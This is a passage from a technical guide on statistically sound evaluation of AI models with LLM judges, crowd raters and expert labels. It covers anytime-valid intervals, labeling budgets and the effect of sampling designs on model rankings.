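In a fixed pool, the average of the items remaining after the first few hundred is no longer exactly θ. This doesn't matter if the evaluator goes through the whole pool, because the errors Δ_t − y_t still form a martingale. Stopping early requires a random order and, for exact validity, an interval designed for sampling without replacement. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) develops such a method for auditing labels in a fixed pool. It typically needed substantially fewer audits than other anytime-valid methods to reach the same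 precision.

### Building an interval by betting

Darling and Robbins introduced anytime-valid intervals, which statisticians call confidence sequences, in 1967. A recent way to build them treats each possible true score as a claim to bet against:

1. Pick a candidate value m and start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each item, choose a bet λ_t using only past data. After the item, multiply the wealth by 1 + λ_t(Δ_t − m).
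3. If the wealth ever reaches 20, reject m permanently.
4. Do this for a fine grid of candidates. The 95% interval runs from the lowest surviving value to the highest.

If m is the true score, Δ_t − m averages zero given the past, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, wealth that starts at 1 and never falls below zero in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The confidence interval therefore contains the true score at every check in at least 95% of evaluations, whatever rule the evaluator uses to stop.

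For example, suppose humans label every item and the candidate is m = 0.5. With a bet of 1, each pass multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each failure multiplies it by 0.5. After eight passes in a row the wealth is 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6, which is above the threshold of 20, so the evaluator rejects 0.5. If the true pass rate were 0.5, the wealth would reach 20 by chance in at most 5% of evaluations.

Zrnic and Candès outline this extension in an appendix. It applies to active inference because the terms share a mean and, when π has a positive minimum, stay within known bounds. They tried a single-look version on the Pew survey data. Active inference still gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling or human labels alone, but all the intervals covered the truth more often than intended, so they were wider than necessary.

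Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, extend the approach beyond averages. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if a hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. The wealth in the betting game is one example. Their method takes the factor e(y) by which a label would multiply the wealth and replaces it with

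e(f) + (e(y) − e(f)) × ξ/π

This has the same expected value as e(y), so the game stays fair. For an average, e(y) is 1 + λ(y − m), and the formula reduces to 1 + λ(Δ − m), the same bet as before. The general form also covers tasks such as detecting when a deployed model's error rate has changed. Such monitoring has no planned end, so an ordinary interval does not suit it. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) uses a similar bet to keep a system's error rate below a limit. Its guarantee holds for any sequence of labeling policies that keeps π above a positive minimum.

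### How the smallest labeling probability affects the width

Wealth cannot go below zero, so the largest possible term limits how large the bets can be. Let p be the smallest labeling probability. With scores and labels between 0 and 1, Δ lies between 1 − 1/p and 1/p. It reaches the lower extreme when the judge gives a score of 1 to an item that a human rejects. To keep wealth from going below zero in that case, the bet against a candidate m below the true score can be at most 1/(m + 1/p − 1), which is roughly p.

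This cap limits precision. With a constant bet λ, the logarithm of the wealth after N items is at most λN times the gap between the estimate and m. Rejecting a candidate requires a wealth of 20, whose logarithm is 3.0, so the evaluator cannot reject any candidate within about 3/(Np) of the estimate. The table gives this limit for a pool of 10,000 items and a budget of 400 labels.

| Sampling rule | Smallest π | Possible range of a term | Smallest possible margin |
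|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4% | −24 to 25 | ±0.75 points |
| At least half uniform | 2% | −49 to 50 | ±1.5 points |
| Overconfident judge, no floor | 0.25% | −399 to 400 | ±12 points |

The actual margins are wider because the terms also vary. But with the overconfident judge, the cap on bets is enough by itself to make the interval nearly useless, so a floor on the labeling probabilities improves both the interval and the estimate.

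Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, study this tradeoff when the evaluator can choose any question from a fixed benchmark at each step. They use earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly. If every question is equally likely to be chosen next, the largest bet against a candidate score of 0.8 is 1/(0.8 + 1) = 0.56. If one question has a tenth of that chance, the largest bet falls to 1/(0.8 + 10) = 0.09, even when the evaluator chooses a different question.

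Their main sampling rule picks questions to speed up whichever end of the current interval is moving inward more slowly. Inaccurate predictions and very uneven sampling probabilities slow this down, so they mixed the rule with uniform sampling and with questions chosen to improve the predictions. On some of their synthetic datasets, uniform sampling alone still did better than the more adaptive rules.

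Simpler intervals depend even more heavily on p. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) builds separate anytime-valid intervals for the judge's average score and its average error, then combines them. It treats each weighted error as if it could fall anywhere from −1/p to 1/p, so the margin is proportional to 1/p. The result is valid for any permitted labeling policy but very conservative. With 10,000 items and a floor of 2%, such a bound has a margin of about ±136 points even if it is checked only once, which is wider than the whole scale. Betting gives much narrower intervals because it adapts to how much the terms actually vary.

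### The price of an anytime-valid interval

In large samples, an evaluator can use the estimated variance in place of the worst-case range. Let S be the sum of the differences Δ_t − m and V the sum of their estimated variances. If the terms are normally distributed with mean m, a bettor whose wealth is exp(λS − λ²V/2) is playing a fair game. No single λ works well at every sample size, so the method averages the wealth over many values of λ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance ρ². The average is

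exp{ ρ²S² / (2(1 + ρ²V)) } / √(1 + ρ²V)

Keeping the candidates for which this is below 1/α gives an asymptotic confidence sequence:

estimate ± standard error × √{ (1 + 1/v) × (ln(1 + v) + 2 ln(1/α)) }

where v is ρ²V, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of labels. Here α is the allowed error rate, 0.05 for a 95% interval. The evaluator chooses ρ in advance to make the multiplier smallest at a planned number of labels, which happens when v is about 8. If that number is 400, the multiplier is 3.85 at 40 labels, 3.26 at 100, 3.03 at 400 and 3.13 at 1,600. An ordinary interval uses 1.96 throughout.

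The next table applies several multipliers to the example pool with 400 labels, using active inference with half of its probability spread uniformly. For five planned looks, it uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error rate equally among the looks. The last row uses a bound from Sfyraki and Wang for a pool of 10,000 items.

| Type of interval | Multiplier | Margin with 400 labels | Labels needed relative to an ordinary interval |
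|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one look | 1.96 | ±2.1 points | 1 |
| Five planned looks | 2.58 | ±2.8 points | 1.7 |
| Asymptotic confidence sequence | 3.03 | ±3.2 points | 2.4 |
| Sfyraki and Wang's bound | 9.1 | ±9.8 points | 22 |

An evaluator who expects to use the whole budget should therefore plan to check the interval only once or a few times. Continuous monitoring is useful when the answer may be clear early. If the only question is whether the model in the example pool scores above 80%, the asymptotic interval would typically exclude 80% after about 75 labels. But by then humans would have labeled only about 35 items the judge was confident about, and in half of evaluations they would have found no failures among them. In those evaluations the estimated variance would be too small, so it is sensible to require a minimum number of labels before the first check. The betting interval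 doesn't have this weakness because its coverage doesn't rely on a variance estimate.

### Sfyraki and Wang's bound and experiments

Sfyraki and Wang analyze the sequential procedure under the assumption that no term is larger than G in absolute value. For a planned pass through T items, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the error after every item t is at most

(2/T) × max{ 2√S_t, (G + |θ|)√L } × √L + (1 − t/T)|θ|

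Here S_t is the sum of the terms' variances up to item t, and L is ln(ln(T)/δ). The formula's last part appears because the running estimate divides by T from the start, so halfway through the pool it is only about half the true score. Dividing by t instead removes that part and replaces the 2/T in front with 2/t.

Under the sampling rule in the table, the variances determine the bound. With the overconfident judge and no floor, G is about 400, so the other term in the maximum determines the bound instead, and the margin is ±42 points. The bound depends on the true variances, which the evaluator does not know, so it is more useful for showing how quickly the estimate converges than for reporting results. Sfyraki and Wang use ordinary normal intervals in their experiments.

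They also looked for the best labeling probability when it can depend on past items but not on the current one. Their method uses an online learning algorithm to adjust the probability after each item, up to a maximum of the budget divided by the number of items. The algorithm quickly settles at that maximum and so samples uniformly. This follows almost directly from the setup, because a higher labeling probability always reduces the variance and the maximum applies to each item separately.

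The results were similar to those from the comparison of different values of τ. In 50 trials on each of the same four datasets, this nearly uniform method gave intervals about as wide as those from active inference with τ = 0.5. Coverage was high for both, though 50 trials are too few to reliably distinguish 95% coverage from 90%. Looking at the current item could still help in theory, but it showed no benefit in these tests.

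### Intervals that fail with only one look

Liu and colleagues measured coverage on the 19 AttributedQA systems with 250 labels each. The evaluator checked the results only once, after using the whole budget, so early stopping could not have affected coverage. The table shows the range of coverage across systems for nominal 95% intervals.

| How the second-round quotas were set | Estimator | Coverage |
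|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores only | Pooling | 93.75–95.08% |
| Half learned from the pilot, half proportional | Pooling | 92.17–94.02% |
| Half learned from the pilot, half from the judge's scores | Pooling | 88.09–93.54% |
| Learned from the pilot | Composite | 84.97–92.99% |
| Learned from the pilot | Pooling | 75.24–91.22% |

Composite and its variance estimate are both unbiased, yet its confidence intervals missed the true value up to three times as often as they should. To find out why, Liu and colleagues kept the same point estimates but replaced each estimated variance with the estimator's actual variance, computed from the full set of human labels. Coverage rose to between 93.97% and 95.20%, so the problem was the width of the intervals.

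The estimated variances were, on average, within 1% of the actual variance. But depending on the system, the median estimate was only 55 to 75% of the actual variance, and 27 to 46% of samples gave an estimate less than half of it. A 95% confidence interval computed from half the actual variance covers the true value only about 83% of the time.

In a small stratum, an unbiased variance estimate can be too low most of the time. Suppose a stratum has a pass rate of 90% and gets two labels. The labels agree 82% of the time, which makes the estimated variance zero. In the other 18% of cases, the estimate is 0.5. The average estimate is therefore 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09, which is exactly the true variance.

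Pooling has the same problem and is also biased under learned quotas. Using the actual variance raised its coverage from 75.24–91.22% to 86.76–95.06%, and also subtracting the measured bias brought it to 94.74–95.24%. On the system with the lowest coverage, correcting only the variance left a shortfall about as large as a bias of 0.8 standard errors would cause.

An asymptotic confidence sequence is wider, so it would miss the true value less often. It would not properly fix either problem, though, because it still relies on an estimated variance and an unbiased estimate.

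Intervals can also miss the true value too often when the design is fixed. With 100 labels and quotas based on the judge's confidence, the interval for "Post + reranking" contained the true value only 85.53% of the time. Fitting a separate correction weight in each of ten strata also reduced coverage slightly on the preference datasets, to 92.42 to 93.68%, compared with 94.50 to 95.42% for a fitted correction without score strata.

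Liu and colleagues recommend testing the exact combination of design, estimator and interval on old, fully labeled data, using the planned number of labels. If coverage is too low, they suggest merging strata that have few labels, or labeling more items in them, and then repeating the test.

### Hard and expected budgets

A hard budget is a maximum number of labels. Deciding whether to label each item by an independent coin flip meets only an expected budget, which fixes the average number of labels over repeated runs. In Liu and colleagues' tests on AttributedQA, the robust version averaged just over 250 labels per system, as intended, but exceeded 250 in about 48% of runs. The overshoot was probably small in most of those runs, because the number of labels drawn after the 32-label pilot has an expected value of 218 and a standard deviation of at most 13.

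If an evaluator stops labeling when the money runs out, items late in the order have a lower chance of a label than their recorded π, so the weights are wrong. Suppose the budget runs out with 5% of the pool left, and the judge's scores are 0.08 too low on average. If the remaining items keep their uncorrected scores, the estimate is about 0.004 too low.

The GLIDE library's capped version of active inference instead averages only over the items reached before the budget runs out. The items must be in random order, and even then the average is not exactly unbiased, because the number of items reached depends on the coin flips. The cap also leaves some labels unused. On AttributedQA, the method used about 245 of 250 on average. On HelpSteer3 with Qwen's scores, allowing for the unused labels raises the method's advantage in squared error over the stratified human mean from about 1% to 5%.

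The evaluator can also reduce the labeling probabilities as the budget runs down. In the sequential version of OPAL, Ma and Candès cap each item's probability according to the remaining budget. The estimate stays unbiased if the evaluator records the reduced probabilities and none of them reaches zero. But if every item has a positive probability and is selected by an independent coin flip, there is always some chance of selecting more items than the budget allows.

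Stratified sampling and the fixed-size versions of active inference satisfy both requirements by drawing an exact number of items. An evaluator who needs to make decisions item by item can instead use an anytime-valid interval and stop when the budget runs out, if not before. The interval is valid at that point, provided that the items arrive in random order and the calculation includes only those already processed.

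## How should a budget be split among AI judges, crowd raters and experts?

Most of the money should usually go to experts, even when cheaper raters score nearly all the items. In the example below, a judge's score costs 1 cent, a pair of crowd labels 80 cents and an expert label $40. The best split spends 86% of the budget on experts, 12% on the crowd and less than 2% on the judge. This split costs 60% less than using experts alone for the same precision. The right share for each type of rater depends on its price and on how much information it adds about expert labels beyond what cheaper raters provide.

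### One judge and one human rater

Most calculations so far treated the judge's scores as free. Angelopoulos and colleagues instead fix a total budget and let the evaluator choose how many items the judge scores and what share of them humans label. They assume an unlimited supply of new items.

Let V be the variance of the human labels, M the judge's mean squared error, π the labeling rate, and c the price of a judge score divided by the price of a human label. For T items, with cost measured in human labels,

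cost = T × (π + c)

variance = (V − M + M/π) / T

A higher labeling rate makes each item more expensive, so the budget covers fewer items. A lower rate makes the correction for the judge's errors noisier. The best balance is

π = √( c × M / (V − M) )

Humans should therefore label a larger share of the items when the judge is expensive or inaccurate.

Suppose half the outputs pass, so V is 0.25. The judge has a squared error of 0.10, and each of its scores costs 1% as much as a human label. The best share of items for humans to label is √(0.01 × 0.10/0.15), or about 8%. To match the precision of 400 human labels, the judge scores 2,200 items and humans label 180 of them. The judge's scores cost as much as 22 human labels, so the total cost is equal to 202 labels, about half the cost of using human labels alone. Halving or doubling the share that humans label raises the cost by only about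 5%.

With a free judge, the cost would have been 40% of the human-only cost instead of 50%. The judge's price makes this much difference, even at 1% of the human price, because the judge scores about 12 items for every human label.

### When to drop the judge

According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, humans should label every item once M reaches V/(1 + c). But their condition includes the cost of a judge score on every item even when humans label them all, so dropping the judge becomes cheaper at a lower M. For example, if the judge costs 10% as much as a human and has a squared error of 0.20, the formula gives a labeling rate of 63%, which costs 7% more than using human labels alone.

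With a tuned correction weight, M/V becomes 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between judge scores and human labels. The judge then saves money only if

ρ > 2√c / (1 + c)

The correlation has to exceed 0.20 for a judge that costs 1% as much as a human, and 0.57 for one that costs 10% as much. If the judge has already scored the whole pool, that money is already spent, so only the number of human labels matters.

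### How many human reviews a target precision needs

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* starts from the precision an evaluator wants. Let n* be the number of human reviews that would achieve it without a judge. If the judge scores N items, the number of reviews needed under uniform sampling is

n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n* − ρ²/N)

Adding judge scores (raising N) lowers n toward a minimum of n* × (1 − ρ²). The table uses the paper's example of n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.70. The last column adds the assumption that a judge score costs 1% as much as a human review.

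| Items the judge scores | Human reviews needed | Total cost in human reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 93 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 80 |
| 2,000 | 65 | 85 |
| 10,000 | 61 | 161 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 judge scores saves nine reviews but costs as much as 90. With a weak judge, the savings from extra scores become small even sooner. With n* = 100 and ρ² = 0.10, doubling the number of judge scores from 200 to 400 reduces the reviews needed only from 95 to 92.

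The main risk is overestimating ρ² from a small pilot. If an evaluator plans 65 human reviews and 2,000 judge scores assuming ρ² = 0.70, but the true value is 0.50, the result will be only as precise as 126 human reviews, instead of the 200 expected. The paper recommends planning with a deliberately low value of ρ².

The same framework can set a separate review rate for each stratum. In an example with two equal strata, 1,000 items and n* = 200, the judge explains 80% of the variance in the first stratum and 30% in the second. The best split requires 94 reviews, a uniform rate about 102, and a poor split, which reviews 30% of the first stratum and 9% of the second, 195. Most of the benefit therefore comes from avoiding a bad split.

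Evaluators may also be able to reuse human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a human-labeled calibration set to measure how often a judge passes good outputs and fails bad ones, then correct its average score on the test set. Their estimate stays unbiased when the calibration and test sets differ in their share of good outputs, as long as the judge's two rates stay the same. But the correction magnifies noise. For a judge that passes 95% of good outputs and fails 60% of bad ones, the correction divides by 0.95 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.55, so a one-point error in the judge's average becomes a 1.8-point error in the corrected score.

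### Labeling rates that vary by item

When the judge's expected squared error u(x) differs between items, Angelopoulos and colleagues' best rule is

π(x) = γ√u(x) if √u(x) is at most τ, and 1 otherwise

This is the square-root rule from active statistical inference, with two additions. The multiplier γ now depends on prices instead of a preset number of labels, and humans label every item whose expected error is above the threshold τ. For a given threshold,

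γ = √{ (c + share of items above τ) / (V − average of u(x), counting items above τ as 0) }

with an upper limit of 1/τ, which keeps every probability at or below 1. There is no formula for the best threshold, but a computer can try a range of values and keep the cheapest.

The table applies both rules to the example pool, assuming a calibrated judge and an unlimited supply of similar items. Each entry is the cost of using only human labels divided by the cost of the design at the same precision.

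| Judge's price relative to a human label | One labeling rate for all items | Rates that vary by item |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 1.56 | 2.28 |
| 1% | 1.35 | 1.92 |
| 10% | 1.02 | 1.38 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 1.15 |

At a judge price of 1%, humans label 13% of all items under the single rate. Under the varying rates, they label 7% of the confident items and 26% of the unsure ones. At 20%, a single rate costs more than having no judge, but the varying rates still save money, with humans labeling every unsure item and 30% of the confident ones.

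### What the experiments found

Angelopoulos and colleagues first used simulated data, where the best policies can be calculated exactly. They measured the error ratio, a policy's squared error divided by the squared error from using human labels alone at the same budget. For both policies, the ratio rose toward 1 as the judge became less accurate or more expensive.

Their simulation of pass/fail labels produces the judge's verdict by flipping the human label with a probability that can differ between items. Suppose the judge is wrong on 10% of items, half the outputs pass and the judge costs 1% as much as a human. If every item has the same 10% chance of being misjudged, their formulas give an error ratio of 0.50 whether the human labeling rate is the same for all items or varies between them. If the evaluator could tell which items the judge gets wrong, the ratio would still be 0.50 with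 a single labeling rate but would fall to 0.08 with varying rates. Real uncertainty estimates fall between these extremes.

On real data, they were much closer to the first. In the Chatbot Arena tests from the section on pilots, varying the rate helped noticeably only when the data was restricted to the easiest and hardest pairs. The total saving over using the expensive rater alone was about 50% on those pairs and about 60% on all pairs.

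Selection added little on two more datasets, for different reasons. On ImageNet, where the target was an image classifier's accuracy, both policies were much better than human labels alone, but varying the rate added almost nothing. A policy given the actual errors did far better, so the classifier's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. On the Seahorse summaries, both policies gained little, and even using the judge's actual errors barely helped because the judge was inaccurate on nearly every kind of item. A team without good uncertainty estimates can therefore start with a single, well-chosen rate.

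### Choosing among several judges

A more accurate judge isn't always worth its price. Suppose a small model's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with human labels and each costs 0.1% as much as a human label, while a large model's scores have a correlation of 0.7 and each costs 5% as much. At the best labeling rate for each model, the total cost is 67% of the cost of human labels alone with the small model and 76% with the large one. The large model is the better choice only if its scores cost less than about 2.2% as much as human labels.

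The evaluator can also combine AI judges, crowd raters and experts. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents MultiPPI, a method that lets any subset of raters score any number of items. It uses the price of each subset and the covariances between raters to find the sample sizes and correction weights that minimize the variance within the budget. When the covariances are known, no other estimator has a lower worst-case error for the same budget.

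One arrangement it can choose is a cascade, in which each rater corrects a cheaper one. Suppose a small model's average is 0.77 on 50,000 items. On 2,000 items, a large model averages 0.86 and the small one 0.78. On 200 items, humans average 0.80 and the large model 0.84. With all correction weights set to 1, the estimate is

0.77 + (0.86 − 0.78) + (0.80 − 0.84) = 0.81

The large model's scores correct the small model's, and human labels correct the large model's. Each correction needs a random sample, but each sample can be smaller than the one before it.

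Cowen-Breen and colleagues tested MultiPPI with 250 labels already in hand, so the budget paid only for additional AI scores. These experiments therefore show how to divide money among judges, not between judges and humans. MultiPPI had a lower squared error than every fixed choice of judges at every budget in three tests:

- On Chatbot Arena, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best single choice at small budgets, and using it together with Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at large ones. Using Pro alone was never the best option, because it cost more and correlated no better with human preferences.
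- On ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions that may contain errors, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each solution after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning. Short reasoning was best at small budgets and longer reasoning at large ones. More reasoning did not generally reduce the judge's bias, so human labels remained necessary.
- In a test of factual accuracy in biographies, copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite debated each claim. Adding a debater raised accuracy more than adding a round of debate. The "truth" here was a majority vote of a stronger Gemini model, not a human label.

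At very small budgets, MultiPPI provably spends everything on the judge, or combination of judges, that explains the most variance per dollar. At large budgets, its 95% intervals in the biography test contained the true value about 94% of the time. The evaluator estimates the correction weights from the same 250 labels, which causes a small bias that buying more AI scores doesn't remove. The problem disappeared with 1,000 labels.

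*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) solves a related but different problem, how to divide repeated queries to one judge among items to minimize the largest error in any item's score. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends this to several judges with different prices. Repeated queries reduce a judge's random variation but can't correct a bias it shows every time.

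### Passing doubtful cases upward

Another way to save money is to start with a cheap judge and send only the doubtful cases to a better one. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had Mistral-7B judge each pair of responses first. If its confidence was not above a threshold set with 500 human labels, the pair went to GPT-3.5 and then, if necessary, to GPT-4. If none of the models was confident enough, the pair got no verdict.

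The thresholds guarantee a chosen level of agreement with humans on the pairs that get a verdict. With a target of 85% agreement on Chatbot Arena, the cascade judged 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of runs. It used GPT-4 for less than a fifth of its verdicts.

Much of the cost came from measuring confidence, which involved prompting each model several times with examples from different simulated annotators. With five simulated annotators, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one, it cost 0.66 times as much and still judged 61% of the pairs.

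The average over the judged pairs can be a poor estimate for the whole pool, even when agreement on those pairs is high. Jung and colleagues found that the pairs without a verdict were more contested, with an average of 81.5% of annotators choosing the majority answer, compared with 90.2% on the judged pairs. If 63% of the pairs are clear, and a model wins 70% of those and 50% of the contested ones, its true win rate is 62.6%. Leaving out the contested pairs would raise the estimate to 70%.

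Sending the contested pairs to humans doesn't correct the judge's errors on the pairs it scored. At 85% agreement, those errors still make up 9.5% of the pool. If two thirds of them favor the same model, the win rate is off by 3.2 points, however many humans label the contested pairs.

As with any selective labeling, the fix is to give the confident cases some chance of a human label too, as Angelopoulos and colleagues' threshold rule does. Suppose the overconfident judge scores 10,000 items from the example pool, and humans label all 2,000 unsure ones. If the judge's scores are used for the rest, the estimated pass rate is 0.900, but the true rate is 0.884. Having humans label 200 randomly chosen confident items, and using those labels to estimate the pass rate of all 8,000, removes this bias and leaves a margin of error of about ±1.5 percentage points.

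### Crowd labels as another imperfect judge

When crowd raters make mistakes, their labels can bias an estimate just as a judge's scores can. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) therefore treats only an expert's decision as the truth. The judge scores every item, crowd raters label a random sample, and an expert reviews a random part of that sample.

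Let m be a prediction of the expert's label based on the crowd labels and the judge's score. If π is the chance that an item goes to the crowd, and r is the chance that a crowd-labeled item then goes to an expert, the item contributes

f + (m − f)/π if it has crowd labels, plus (y − m)/(πr) if it also has an expert label

Suppose the judge gives an item 0.9, the crowd labels lower the prediction to 0.7, and an expert would reject it, for a label of 0. With π = 0.2 and r = 0.25, the item's contribution is 0.9 without crowd labels, −0.1 with crowd labels alone and −14.1 with an expert label as well. These cases have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, so the average contribution is 0, which matches the expert's label. The crowd raters can be biased or share the same mistakes without biasing the estimate.

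An evaluator can send experts a larger share of the items on which crowd raters disagree than of those on which they agree. But the items on which raters agree also need a known, positive chance of expert review, because the raters may agree on a wrong answer.

Chew and Williams tested this on simulated data and on Wikipedia comments, estimating the slope of a regression. The simulations had 50,000 items, with two crowd labels on 10% of them and expert reviews of 10 or 25% of the crowd-labeled items. Coverage stayed at the intended level, and the typical error was 10 to 17% lower than when experts supplied the only human labels. Matching that error without the crowd would take roughly 23 to 45% more expert labels.

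Having experts review only some of the crowd-labeled items saves money if the crowd labels are cheap enough. When experts review a quarter of the items, there are eight crowd labels for every expert label. At 40 cents each, those eight cost $3.20, much less than $10, which is a quarter of the price of a $40 expert label.

### A three-way split

With uniform sampling at each level and accurate predictions, the variance of the three-level estimate is

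(variance the judge explains)/N₁ + (extra variance the crowd explains)/N₂ + (remaining variance)/N₃

where N₁, N₂ and N₃ are the numbers of items that the judge, the crowd and the experts score. For a fixed budget, this is smallest when spending on each rater is proportional to the square root of its price times its share of the variance.

Suppose the judge's scores explain 40% of the variance in expert labels and the crowd's ratings explain another 30%. The remaining 30% can be measured only with expert labels. The table uses the prices from the start of the section, a budget of $4,000 and a true pass rate of 50%.

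| Raters | Judge scores | Items with two crowd labels | Expert labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0 | 0 | 100 | ±9.8 points |
| Judge and experts | 5,100 | 0 | 99 | ±7.7 points |
| Judge, crowd and experts | 6,300 | 610 | 86 | ±6.2 points |

Adding the judge reduces the number of expert labels the budget can buy by only about one, and adding the crowd reduces it by about 12 more. Experts still receive most of the budget because their labels are expensive and the remaining variance is large.

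### More items or more labels per item

If the target is the average human score, spreading single labels over more items is usually better than collecting several labels per item. With K labels on each of N items, the variance is

(variance between items + rater noise/K) / N

If N items each get K labels and the total N × K is fixed, the variance of the estimated mean score is smallest at K = 1. Labeling the same item more than once helps if new items are expensive to create or the pool runs out. When the variance from rater noise equals the variance between items, a second label is worthwhile only if a new item costs more than two labels.

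The answer changes if the target is the share of items that most raters would accept. Suppose 60% of raters would accept each item. With one label per item, the average acceptance rate is 60%, but a majority of three raters accepts 65% of the items, a majority of five accepts 68%, and a majority of a very large group accepts all of them. Collecting more single labels doesn't remove this difference, so the evaluator must decide what counts as the truth before setting K.

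Even for majority votes, some labels are redundant. If the first three of five raters agree, the other two can't change the result. Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, predicted which further labels were unlikely to change the majority vote. On two computer-vision datasets, they removed over 35% of the repeated labels and kept more than 99.9% of the majority votes unchanged.

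More labels per item also help when the evaluation compares a model with the full range of human opinion. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons between a model that matched human raters and one with 30% of its responses randomly altered. On a set of conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, metrics based on the spread of ratings needed 40 to 100 labels per item to detect the difference with 1,000 labels in total. On a set of social media comments, accuracy against the majority vote needed one label per item.

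The number of different raters also mattered in the simulation. The comments came in batches of 20, and the same people labeled every comment in a batch. Once the simulation accounted for this, the number of labels needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. The precision of an average score also depends on the number of raters. If five raters label everything and their strictness varies with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average has a standard error of at least 2.2 points, no matter how many items they label.

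## Do better score estimates pick the better model?

More precise scores do not always lead to a better choice of model. The choice depends on the error in the difference between two scores, and a sampling design can reduce the error in each score while increasing the error in the difference. When Liu and colleagues ranked 19 question-answering systems with 250 human labels each, allocating labels by the judge's uncertainty made 13 of the scores more precise but picked the wrong winner three times as often as proportional allocation did. Choosing items to compare the models, rather than to estimate each score, can save many labels, though most of the evidence for this comes from classifiers, automatic scoring and simulated votes.

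### Why labeling the same questions helps

For two models A and B, the variance of the estimated difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the two estimates tend to be too high or too low together. This happens when humans label both models' answers to the same questions. If the sample contains too many hard questions, both estimates come out too low, and most of that error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

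Suppose A is the model in the example pool, with a true score of 88.4%, and B scores 86.4% on the same questions. On 5% of the questions only A is right, and on 3% only B is. If the evaluator draws 400 questions separately for each model, the difference in scores has a margin of error of ±4.6 points, and B comes out ahead about 20% of the time. If the evaluator uses the same 400 questions for both, the margin is ±2.8 points, and B comes out ahead about 8% of the time.

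*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls comparing models question by question a "free" reduction in variance and recommends it wherever practicable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half the problems, comparing them problem by problem lowers the smallest significant gap from 11 points to 8. Also averaging several answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. Averaging takes little extra work when a program checks the answers, but in a human evaluation someone must label every extra answer.

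### How tailored selection loses the benefit

Suppose humans rate two models' answers from 1 to 10, on questions split evenly between coding and writing. Model A's ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 on coding and 1.5 on writing, and model B's have the reverse. Within each subject, the two models' ratings on the same question have a correlation of 0.8.

With 400 labels per model, Neyman allocation gives A 250 labels on coding and 150 on writing, and gives B the reverse. Compared with 200 labels on each subject, this lowers the variance of each model's score by 6%. But it also reduces the number of questions labeled for both models from 200 to 150 in each subject. The other 100 labels in each subject cover only one model, so their noise doesn't cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, and the variance of the difference rises by 28%.

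| Variance of the difference × labels per model | Same questions where possible | Questions drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| 200 labels on each subject | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Quotas tailored to each model | 3.2 | 8.0 |

Tailored quotas reduce the variance of the difference only when the evaluator draws questions separately for each model, and separate draws lose far more precision than the quotas gain.

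### The leaderboard test

In each replay, Liu and colleagues shuffled the 1,000 AttributedQA questions once and used that order for all 19 systems. For each stratum, they selected its first questions in that order until they filled its quota. The systems therefore shared many labeled questions, even though each had its own strata. At 250 labels per system, a full leaderboard requires 4,750 labels.

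| Labels per system | Wrong winner, proportional quotas | Wrong winner, uncertainty-based quotas |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.10% | 14.21% |
| 250 | 0.93% | 2.79% |
| 350 | 0.16% | 0.74% |

At 250 labels, that means proportional quotas picked the true best system in 99.07% of replays and uncertainty-based quotas in 97.21%.

Across the leaderboard as a whole, uncertainty-based quotas raised the variance of the difference between two systems by 12% on average, and about 80% of that increase came from lower covariance.

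Uncertainty-based quotas made the choice of winner less reliable mainly because they made the best system's score less precise. That system, "RTR + reranking", had a true score of 71.4%, ahead of RTR-10 at 65.5% and RTR-12 at 63.3%, and was one of the two reranking systems that the quotas had harmed most. In its comparisons with those two rivals, covariance accounted for only about 9% and 22% of the increase in variance. Scores for 13 other systems became more precise, but this did not make up for the loss of precision in the leader's score.

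Liu and colleagues also drew the questions separately for each system. As the ratings example would suggest, uncertainty-based quotas then put slightly fewer pairs of systems in the wrong order than proportional quotas did (7.66% against 7.82%). But both error rates were higher than with shared questions, and proportional quotas still picked the winner more often, in 98.04% of replays compared with 96.04% for uncertainty-based quotas.

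Adding a pilot changed the results again. The table uses shared questions and 250 labels per system, including any pilot labels. In designs with a pilot, each stratum's average includes all its labels (Pooling).

| Quotas | Pairs in the wrong order | True best system picked | True top three recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, no pilot | 6.68% | 99.07% | 96.16% |
| Uncertainty-based, no pilot | 6.85% | 97.21% | 94.49% |
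| Uncertainty-based after a pilot | 6.41% | 98.67% | 96.08% |
| Learned from the pilot | 6.43% | 99.30% | 94.21% |
| Half learned, half proportional | 6.27% | 99.29% | 96.25% |
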